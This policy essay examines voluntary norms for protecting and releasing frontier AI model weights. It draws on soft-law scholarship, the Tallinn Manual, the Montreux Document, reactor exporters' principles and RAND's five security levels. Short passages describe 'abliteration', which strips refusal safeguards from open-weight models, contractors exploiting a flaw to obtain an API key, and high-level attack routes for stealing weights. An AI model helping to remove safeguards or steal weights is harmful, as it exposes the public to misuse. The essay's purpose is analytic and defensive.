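# Non-binding norms for securing and sharing frontier AI model weights

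## Model weights and the meaning of soft law

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it can do. Anyone who has them can run, alter and copy the model. Governments, researchers and AI companies have therefore proposed rules on how developers should protect weights and when they should share them. Many of these rules are norms without legal force. A norm is a shared expectation of how certain actors should behave, whether or not it is written down. Expert groups often draft norms on weights, and AI companies have adopted some of them as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models existing at the time they are built. It is an open question whether these unenforceable norms change what developers do.

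### What a copy costs

A developer trains a model by running a very large number of examples through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs are as intended. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, points out that the weights are only one component. The model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), its training data and the training procedure also affect performance. But most of the expense goes into producing the weights, which is why RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on protecting them. Reproducing the weights without copying them requires assembling the computing power, data and algorithmic techniques again. A thief needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model like GPT-4 at under half a cent per thousand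 tokens (about 750 words).

The cost of training has grown quickly. RAND put it at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using data to July 2026, finds that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times what it did at the time of GPT-4. Developing a model costs more than the final run, because many experiments come first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers more than training.

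A copy of a model's weights, however, is a file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. The size helps the defender a little, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document or an architecture that an engineer has memorized. But a commercial model has to serve customers at all hours, so its developer cannot simply keep it on computers with no outside connection.

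### Why nobody can recall a copy

A closed-weight model's weights stay under its developer's control. Customers use the model through a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), while the computing happens on machines the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore monitor requests and cut off users. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access had lasted several weeks, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. Without the weights, the contractors could no longer use the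 models once Anthropic closed the route.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. (The term is narrower than "open source", which also implies public source code.) According to NTIA, once the weights are released, users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) for far less than it costs to build one, and can remove its safeguards the same way. The developer can no longer see what they do. Users run the model on hardware they own or rent, which lets a hospital keep patient records in-house but also lets a criminal hide his prompts. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests is common and is known as "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. People also get around the safeguards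 of closed models, usually with cleverly worded prompts, but the developers of those models can respond.

A developer who regrets releasing a model can delete the file from Hugging Face, but not the copies that people have already made and can pass on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders serve the file to one another, so there is no central copy to remove. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either. NTIA notes, however, that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective than they are against someone using a private laptop. Such demands might keep a stolen model off the big cloud services, but the developer still could not recover the file.

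The standard example of a weight leak is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models and offered the weights to academics and to people in government, civil society and industry laboratories, approving applicants case by case under a noncommercial licence. Within weeks someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. The link spread fast, and CyberScoop noted that someone had filed a request to add it to Meta's own code page. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its release strategy, said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and sent copyright takedown requests. At least one copy went offline. A year later RAND listed LLaMA among the models that had leaked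 irreversibly while they were some of the most capable of their time.

Researchers at Stanford had built a model called Alpaca on top of LLaMA, and *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the period, reported that they were holding back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone less scrupulous could use the leaked copy of LLaMA. Meta's terms still restrained people who were inclined to respect them, but those were presumably the people Meta had worried about least.

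### Securing weights and sharing them

A norm for model weights has to settle who should have them and how developers keep them from everyone else. Keeping them secure is largely a problem of engineering and money, and hardly anyone argues that companies should let them be stolen. Who should have them is disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged that open models carry distinct risks, but argued that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He doubted one of the claimed benefits, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

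In practice, securing model weights and deciding who may have them are linked. Each time Meta approved a request for LLaMA, the files went onto another institution's machines and depended on that institution's security. Likewise, a developer that decides to keep a model closed can do so only as long as its weights stay secure.

RAND observes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. Much the same is true in the harder case, when a different developer releases an equally capable model. If one company spends heavily to guard a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and a competitor then posts weights that are just as good at it, the attacker no longer has a reason to steal from the first company. Its spending still protects its trade secrets but does little for the public. The public benefit of securing weights therefore depends on the gap between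 the best closed models and the best open ones, and where open models are catching up, good security mostly delays attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. That gap is not very wide. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reports that it beats some of them at particular jobs, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

NTIA judges open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models, other technologies and weights that are already public. By that measure, releasing a model no more capable than those already public adds little risk. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The warning seems right, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large change even if no single release looks significant.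 Most research on these models' capabilities also uses models already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

In the sense that fits norms on model weights, soft law means written rules that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. Many legal scholars distinguish soft law from hard law by whether it is binding, and some deny that soft law is law at all because they define law as binding. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed a finer measure, which *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) quotes and adopts. Under their definition, an arrangement is soft law if it falls short of full-strength law in obligation, precision or delegation, so even a binding treaty can be soft law if its wording is vague enough.

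Abbott and Snidal defined the three dimensions with Keohane and other colleagues in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, whose behaviour is then subject to scrutiny under legal procedures. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, resolve disputes over it and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

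| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer) | High | High | Low |
| Technical standard | Low | High | Low |
| Code of conduct (the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies) | Low | Varies | Low |
| Company pledge (a promise to protect weights) | Low | Varies, often low | None, unless the company appoints an outside judge |

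The first two rows follow Abbott and colleagues, who also class the OECD guidelines as non-binding. The rest of the third row and all of the fourth extend their scheme, which they built mainly for states. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of the pledge. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer will apply. An earlier Anthropic report describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". More detailed standards under the policy include one on protecting weights from theft. Anthropic wrote the policy and has since changed it.

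Precision matters more when delegation is missing. A court can define a phrase like "due care" over many cases. Without such a body, the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves, as Abbott and colleagues observe of most international rules. A promise to protect weights from theft could mean protection from an amateur hacker or from a foreign intelligence service. RAND's five security levels are meant to remove that ambiguity by specifying the attacker. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) discuss how regulators should choose between specific and broad wording. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but give developers less certainty. They recommended starting mostly with principles, provided that regulators and third parties closely monitor how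 developers comply. Non-binding norms usually lack that monitoring, which weakens the case for wording them vaguely.

A precisely worded rule is not necessarily strict, though. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but will not for a limit of 55.

The advantages of soft law that Shaffer and Pollack collect from its defenders are mostly practical. It is easier to negotiate and to revise as people learn, and business associations and campaign groups can use it directly. Parties may also promise more when they need not fear enforcement, but hard law makes promises more credible by increasing the consequences of breaking them.

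None of this settles whether soft law works. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether more law-like rules produce more compliance. Shaffer and Pollack add the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so a company could comply fully with a security norm that had not changed its behavior.

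### What counts as an enforcement body

An enforcement body is an organisation with authority to check compliance and penalise breaches, such as a regulator that can inspect a company and fine it. An independent auditor that can only inspect and report is not an enforcement body, because it cannot impose penalties.

Critics, customers and rivals do not qualify either, although any of them can hurt a company, possibly more than a fine would. None of them can insist on seeing how a developer stores its weights, and they act only when it suits them. Customers are an especially weak substitute in this field because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

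Abbott and colleagues arrange delegated powers on a scale that runs from a forum for negotiation, through recommendations and published monitoring, up to binding regulations with central enforcement. Even without central enforcement, published monitoring creates what they call implicit sanctions for actors who want to look trustworthy, and reputation and reciprocity also encourage compliance. A non-binding norm can also become binding through law, contract or a condition of doing business, a process called hardening. For example, the World Bank's policies on matters such as environmental impact assessment become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement.

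By late 2026, non-binding norms on weights coexist with harder rules. Several American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the European Union has a code of practice alongside its binding AI Act, and the US government reviews some models informally. Soft law can fill in the details of binding rules, but Shaffer and Pollack show that actors also promote it to undermine hard law they dislike. Informal review can have real consequences without settled criteria. In June 2026 the US government flagged Anthropic models as dangerous and they went offline. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities at issue minor, and Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives had signed a letter describing the capability in question as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

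## How expert groups draft non-binding norms

A non-binding norm lacks the authority that a legislature gives a statute, so its standing depends a good deal on who wrote it and how. Usually a government, think tank or research centre convenes the group, chooses the participants and finds the money. The participants speak either for themselves or for an employer. They need a way to settle disagreements, because a text that half the group rejects will persuade few people outside it. Many groups write short rules with a longer commentary attached, show drafts to outsiders, and then ask governments or companies to endorse the result.

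Whether participants speak for themselves or for their employers probably matters most. Independent experts can agree to things their employers would refuse, but their agreement commits nobody else. Company representatives can commit their companies, so they are more careful about what they accept. Lawyers writing about cyber operations, governments writing about private military companies and reactor makers writing about their own exports each handled this differently.

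### The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations

In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic and knocked many of them offline. Most of the relevant international law was older than the internet, and governments had said little about how it applied. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, then hosted a multi-year project in which invited experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, names the 2007 attacks as one of the reasons for the project. The first edition of the experts' manual (2013) covered cyber warfare, and the second (2017) added peacetime operations, which are far more common.

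Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former Air Force lawyer, directed the work. About twenty people took part in each edition, most of them academics or military lawyers, and Jensen was one of them. All of them, including those who worked for governments, served in a personal capacity. In the first round, observers from NATO, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined the discussions, but the group did not need their consent.

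The experts adopted each rule by consensus, which pushed the rules towards general wording, and recorded their disagreements in the commentary. Under Rule 69 of the second edition, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. The rule on self-defence also uses scale and effects as its test. The experts accepted that test but disagreed about whether Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, did enough damage to justify self-defence. Rule 4 prohibits operations that violate another state's sovereignty, but the experts disagreed about whether planting malware, destroying data or temporarily taking a service offline would violate it. Much of the practical content is therefore in the commentary, and anyone who reads only the rules will overestimate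 how much the experts agreed.

Participation widened over time. The first group came almost entirely from NATO countries and their close partners, while the second included members from China, Belarus and Thailand. One of them, Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University, had criticised the rules for setting too low a threshold for the use of force. The Dutch foreign ministry also invited government lawyers to comment on drafts of the second edition. More than 50 states took part, but they were not asked to endorse the text.

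The experts presented all this as a report on existing law. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* opens by describing the group's goal as stating "what is the law, right now", which meant June 2012. (*Lex lata* is the law as it stands.) The claim to be reporting existing law gave the Manual much of its influence. A government can ignore advice fairly easily, but it has some reason to reply if a respected group of lawyers reports that it is already bound.

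Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, tested whether states relied on the Manual in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018). They studied 11 cyber operations that took place after the first edition. They found that states' interest in legal certainty in cyberspace was uneven, and that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules. They thought the growing need to coordinate responses to attacks might make states more favourable. In one case, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians in 2016 over attacks on bank websites and an intrusion at a dam in New York State. A government can use an indictment to name a culprit without taking a position on whether the act was a use of force. Governments that carry out cyber operations themselves may well prefer to leave that question open. Admiral Michael Rogers, then the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told senators in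 2014 that the criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified, and that other countries would probably apply their own thresholds.

Eleven operations is a small sample, and public silence is weak evidence because legal advisers mostly advise in private. Mačák's *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, a reply to Efrony and Shany, defended the contribution of non-state groups to cyber law. Rebecca Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* (2017) had earlier suggested a different way to judge the Manual. It described how certain events and processes force a government to decide how it interprets a rule, and influence what it decides. In her account, the two Tallinn projects had this effect whether or not governments agreed with the experts.

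States' later statements fit Ingber's account fairly well. In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, rejected a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, which Rule 4 provides. France's defence ministry took nearly the opposite view in a 2019 paper, but departed from the Manual on what counts as an attack in wartime. Germany cited the Manual in its own position paper in 2021. That year the experts started on a third edition, which is to take account of such statements. Governments now argue with the Manual by name, and lawyers treat it as the leading work on the subject. It is much harder to tell whether any government has called off an operation because of it.

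### The Montreux Document and the security companies' code

Private military and security companies guard buildings, convoys and people in war zones, and some have done work closer to combat. In the early 2000s, people often said that these companies operated in a legal vacuum. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Private military and security companies* (2026), the Swiss government adopted a report on the companies in December 2005 and told its diplomats to start an international initiative. The ICRC became its partner.

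Governments wrote this text through their delegates, who met four times between January 2006 and September 2008. Slater reported for the broadcaster swissinfo that experts from foreign and defence ministries worked on it with some involvement from non-governmental organisations and the security industry. A meeting of government legal advisers endorsed the final draft, and 17 states adopted it by consensus in Montreux, Switzerland. Buzatu, in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*, thinks these outside groups were important in shaping the document, mainly by keeping it relevant to how the industry worked, although only states and international organisations could endorse it.

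The drafters split the document into two parts. The first restates states' existing obligations, grouped by whether a state hires a company, has the company operating on its territory, or is the country where the company is registered. *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*, an article listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the number of obligations as 27. The second part contains 73 good practices, such as licensing and supervising companies. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies* describes the text as "not legally binding as such".

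The split made it easier to agree, because a government could accept the first part without taking on new obligations and treat the second as advice. However, Buzatu notes that the first part's passage on the criminal liability of superiors, who can include company managers, arguably went beyond customary law. People who restate the law have some room to extend it, particularly when no participant objects.

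Endorsement was deliberately informal. States at the last meeting approved the document aloud, and others have since joined by sending a letter to the Swiss foreign ministry. They are called "participating states", a term that avoids the treaty language of signing and ratifying. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs now counts 61 states and three international organisations in its online summary, *The Montreux Document*. Since December 2014 they have had a forum for informal exchange. A United Nations working group drafted a convention on the same companies in 2008, but Buzatu describes it as stalled, with developing countries largely in favour and the United States and Britain strongly opposed.

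At the closing meeting, the industry's representatives welcomed the document but said its weakness was that it relied on states to give it effect, when these companies often work in places where the state is not meeting its obligations. Buzatu reports that they asked Switzerland to help them develop regulation "with teeth" that would apply to companies directly. Industries don't often ask for that, but a year earlier guards from the American company Blackwater had shot civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, and by the time of the meeting it was doubtful that anyone would stand trial. Other firms presumably wanted a way to show they were different.

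Industry associations and companies launched the second project in June 2009, with Swiss help and in consultation with the British and American governments, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*. The first 58 companies signed the code in November 2010. A steering committee with equal representation of companies, governments and civil society then began designing the oversight that the code lacked, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation. By September 2013, 708 companies had signed, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013).

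The association that came out of this, ICoCA, is considerably smaller. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 177 companies, of which 85 are certified, along with 60 civil society groups and eight governments. The company totals are not directly comparable, because signing the code required a declaration, while the association certifies companies, monitors them and handles complaints. Mergers, closures and fees may explain part of the difference, but many of the 708 signatories also seem to have been more willing to sign the code than to accept oversight.

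ICoCA comes close to being an enforcement body, though only for companies that choose to join. Its main sanction is ending a company's membership. ICoCA's *Membership Update Q3 2025* (2025) records two terminations and four new members in three months, without giving reasons for the terminations. Losing membership hurts a company only if its clients care about membership. ICoCA reports that clients increasingly require certification when they buy security services, and membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022. Many companies still haven't joined. In 2026 the Swiss foreign ministry, which has good reason to speak well of the initiative, still called supervision of the industry fragmentary and wrote that in many cases companies and their staff do not properly answer for violations.

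### The reactor exporters' principles

The makers of nuclear power plants wrote their own norm. In October 2008, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought the main vendors together with a group of nuclear experts. According to Carnegie's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, lawyers from the law firm Foley Hoag's corporate responsibility practice helped run the talks. The vendors' representatives drafted the text. Nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted it, according to Carnegie's announcement (2011).

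The six principles cover safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for nuclear damage, nonproliferation and ethics. The vendors drew on their own experience and International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines, and took advice from regulators and plant operators. A company that adopts the *Principles of Conduct* (2013) promises only "good faith efforts" to implement the best practices described, and a breach would be hard to prove unless the company behaved quite badly. The preamble leaves ultimate responsibility for regulating a plant with the country that buys it. Still, Carnegie maintains that the principles often go further than national law.

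The participants planned for revision from the start. According to a note in the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), they first finalised the text in Brussels in May 2011, and any update takes effect on 1 January of the following year. This gave companies time to adjust and let outsiders tell which version applied.

The nine vendors that signed up to the voluntary code included none from China, which was building reactors in Pakistan, although World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* described them as all the current exporters of reactors. By 2016 the list had grown to 12 vendors, still none of them Chinese. Several of the 12 are joint ventures or subsidiaries of others on the list, so there are fewer than 12 independent firms.

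Carnegie arranged periodic meetings at which the vendors reviewed how they were implementing the principles, then suspended the project in 2016. It is hard to tell whether the principles changed any sale, because vendors usually turn down doubtful contracts or insist on better safety terms in private. The project also depended heavily on one convener. Companies that compete for the same contracts may need a neutral host, partly because meetings between competitors can raise antitrust questions, but a think tank can lose interest or funding.

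### What carries over to model weights

The Tallinn method needs a body of law to interpret, and there is hardly any for weights. Laws on trade secrets and computer crime apply to someone who steals a model, but they don't specify how well a developer has to guard it against a foreign intelligence service, or which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release. A group drafting a norm on weights therefore mostly has to propose what developers should do. It cannot tell them that they are already legally bound, which was the claim that made governments respond to the Tallinn experts. Nearly all of its text would be what the Montreux Document calls good practices. The European Union's code of practice for AI is an exception, because its expert drafters were adding detail to an existing law.

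The reactor vendors are a closer match to frontier AI developers. They were a small number of technically sophisticated companies, selling something with military implications and under close attention from governments. But the vendors' norms added to many existing binding rules. The vendors had already committed to following the laws of the exporting and importing countries, and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. A reactor sale also takes years and is impossible to hide, whereas a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and can neglect to protect them for years without anyone outside noticing.

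Separating rules from commentary would suit norms for model weights well, because attackers' methods change quickly and a commentary is easier to revise than a rule that companies have formally adopted. Experts who disagree about whether a particular safeguard would stop a state's hackers could record both views in the commentary. But the need for consensus could push the precise details into the commentary and leave a rule as vague as "protect weights in proportion to the model's capabilities". States at least have some practice publicly debating what the Tallinn rules mean, whereas developers reveal so little about their security that outsiders have trouble joining the debate.

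In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) name three conditions that help a norm spread: the key actors can accept it, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce it. They write about states and weapons, and acknowledge that secrecy obstructs verification. Drafters have little influence over enforcement, but they can make verification easier by choosing requirements that leave evidence. For example, an outsider can establish whether a developer hired a team to try to steal its weights and, with some cooperation, learn how far the team got. Establishing whether a developer has a strong security culture is much harder.

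The Montreux experience suggests that it also matters whom the norms address. Guidance to governments did not reach companies working where governments were weak, as the companies pointed out. Norms for model weights should probably address developers from the beginning. There is also a case for addressing governments, because some of the strongest attackers are intelligence services, and a company can do only so much against them on its own.

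### Who has written soft law for AI

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, then both at Arizona State University, conducted what was then the largest survey of AI soft law. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their summary for Brookings, covers 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards. They defined soft law broadly. Marchant said in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council that it includes a company's rules for itself, professional codes, partnerships with non-governmental organisations, and voluntary programmes that involve government.

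Governments turned out to be the most frequent authors. The public sector alone created 36% of the programmes. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits created 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits another 12%. The pattern varies a great deal by region, as figures from *Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the survey, show:

| Who led the programme | United States | Europe | International |
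|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Companies alone | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Non-profits alone | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Companies and non-profits | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Government and non-profits | 9% | 13% | 2% |
| Government and companies | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| All three | 9% | 17% | 50% |

American companies wrote a far larger share of their country's soft law than European companies did of theirs. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so the American pattern is more relevant to norms on model weights.

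About 30% of the 634 programmes surveyed, or roughly 190, publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. These mechanisms include staff training, internal committees and a senior executive's commitment, as well as third-party verification, so the number that an outsider could check must be smaller. Only 16 programmes were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, while 158 were sets of principles and 344 were recommendations or strategies. A text can leave out a mechanism that exists in practice, or mention one that nobody uses. The survey also stops in 2019, before the weights of language models were much of a policy issue, and its most common themes are the labour market, transparency and ethics. It is therefore a better guide to how people write AI norms than to how any one norm will fare. Gutierrez and Marchant want drafters to include enforcement or implementation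 mechanisms, and reasons to comply, from the beginning, and warn that otherwise the public may see the result as "ethic-washing".

### Whether experts should write the rules

The usual argument for leaving the drafting to experts is speed, but expert drafting is quick only compared with treaties. The security companies' code took 17 months from launch to first signatures, while the UN convention on the same industry never got past a draft. The reactor principles took 31 months. At that pace, a group that started on a norm for weights when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have finished in October 2025, after several newer generations of models had gone on sale.

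A better argument for having experts draft norms is that a legislator is unlikely to know how a data centre might isolate the machines that hold a model's weights, or what doing so would cost. *Learning from the Ethics of AI* (Rochel, 2022) sorted 41 sets of AI guidelines by who issued them and what legal effects they might have, and found one type whose claim to attention rests on expertise. Such a claim can be legitimate, but it is weaker when a group's knowledge is out of date, and knowledge of AI security goes out of date fast.

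Supporters also value experts' independence from commerce, since a professor with no shares in a developer can propose a safeguard that would delay a product. But the people who know best how developers store weights mostly work for developers or sell them security. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen favour soft law for AI while no treaty exists. They say that policymakers either lack information or depend largely on work by the companies that deploy AI, and that much of the relevant research is confidential. A group independent of the industry will therefore struggle to be fully informed about it unless companies agree to give it access.

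The main objection is that nobody authorised these experts to decide anything. The Tallinn lawyers could reply that they were only describing law that states had made. Scientists who restrict their own experiments, as biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, can reply that they are giving up their own freedom first. Independent experts who tell companies what to do with their weights can't give either reply. The objection matters more for sharing weights than for securing them, because disputes about security are mostly technical. Experts can estimate the risks and benefits of releasing a model, but they have no special standing to decide who should bear the risks.

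Narrow membership makes the objection stronger. In the Arizona State survey, 54% of programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, and very few came from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Sweijs and Romansky report similar doubts about the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are among the best known. For weights, narrow membership is also a practical problem, because a group without Chinese developers leaves out the makers of many of the most capable open-weight models, much as the reactor principles left out Chinese vendors. Such a group could write a good norm for closed models, only for the developers of competing open models to ignore it.

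Industry influence is another problem. Wallach and colleagues write that leading AI companies largely control the Partnership on AI, a forum that also includes civil society, and they worry that companies dominate the writing of technical standards. Including a few campaigners does not necessarily reduce that influence. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are guidelines for guarding company sites, agreed by oil and mining companies, governments and non-governmental organisations. According to Buzatu, Amnesty International, Oxfam and most of the other human rights groups left after long criticism that nobody independently checked what the companies did. Most of the civil society organisations that stayed sold human rights consulting to companies.

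ICoCA's founders went furthest to prevent this. Its board has 12 seats, divided equally between companies, governments and civil society, so companies cannot outvote the others. Setting up the association took almost three years, from the first signatures on the code to its founding in September 2013.

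## What a norm for securing weights asks for

Most discussion of how well AI companies guard their weights uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND published in May 2024. A developer that promises SL3, for example, is promising to protect its weights from criminal gangs and its own disgruntled employees, and outsiders can at least debate whether it does.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers wrote the text themselves, so the experts did not have to reach a consensus as the Tallinn lawyers did, and not all of them supported every recommendation. RAND wrote that the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a news report from December 2026, described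 them as a "widely accepted set of standards".

### Attackers and their methods

The levels match five classes of attacker. The least capable are amateurs, such as hobbyists and people who launch the same attack at everyone. The second class is professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target. The third combines famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and employees with a grudge. RAND grouped them because stopping any of them takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

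The remaining two classes consist mainly of states. One covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year. The other covers the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public.

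RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. Another covers weaknesses specific to AI systems. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and blackmail. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world.

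Experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. According to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. The risk is higher for a company that faces many attempts.

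The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about states, spies and break-ins. The evidence is weakest for states, the attackers that worry people most, because they hide their best methods and, according to many of the national security experts RAND interviewed, the public never learns of most top-level state attacks. RAND therefore thinks the scores may be too low.

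RAND generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for everyone below the state classes, which is one reason SL4 differs so much from SL3. RAND also stresses that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company can have excellent network security and still lose its weights because someone left a second, badly protected copy on another server.

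### The five levels

SL1 is roughly what a careful ordinary company does. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, the IT team installs updates within about two weeks, and the company encrypts the weights and reviews its own security at least once a year. RAND considers this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the company applies ordinary security measures thoroughly. It keeps weights only on servers, tests employees with fake phishing emails, and has an outside firm test its defences. Someone qualified to deal with a breach is on call at all hours. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

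At SL3, a company assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a staff account or a software flaw nobody else knows about. The company therefore keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines it shares with no other organisation. It checks employees' backgrounds and pays an elite outside team to attempt a theft, giving the team staff credentials and the system's code. It also needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

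At SL4, the company no longer relies on software for anything critical and builds the most important limits into hardware. The weights sit in a physically separate installation, with no phones or laptops nearby. The company vets its investors, and its security team can veto product decisions. RAND asks for four independent layers of security because a state may know of many undisclosed software flaws at once. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, though the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use in 2024.

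SL5 resembles how governments handle their most sensitive intelligence. Apart from the copies that serve users, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards protect the site, the company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and there are eight independent layers of defence. Nobody can recover a lost key to the weights.

### Who can read the weights

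Limits on access show how the demands grow from one level to the next. The table follows RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

| Level | Who has access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | The company logs which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Only from the internal network, with a physical security key |
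| SL3 | At most 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy |
| SL4 | As SL3, with vetting like that for staff who handle US nuclear weapons | Hardware caps everything leaving the installation, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | As SL4, but nobody works alone | On an isolated network, or through a sealed device that can run the model but cannot output its weights |

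The biggest change comes between SL2 and SL3. Up to SL2 the company decides who may open the weights file, while from SL3 it tries to ensure that hardly anyone needs to. Most employees want the model's answers, so an interface that takes and returns text is enough for them. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out.

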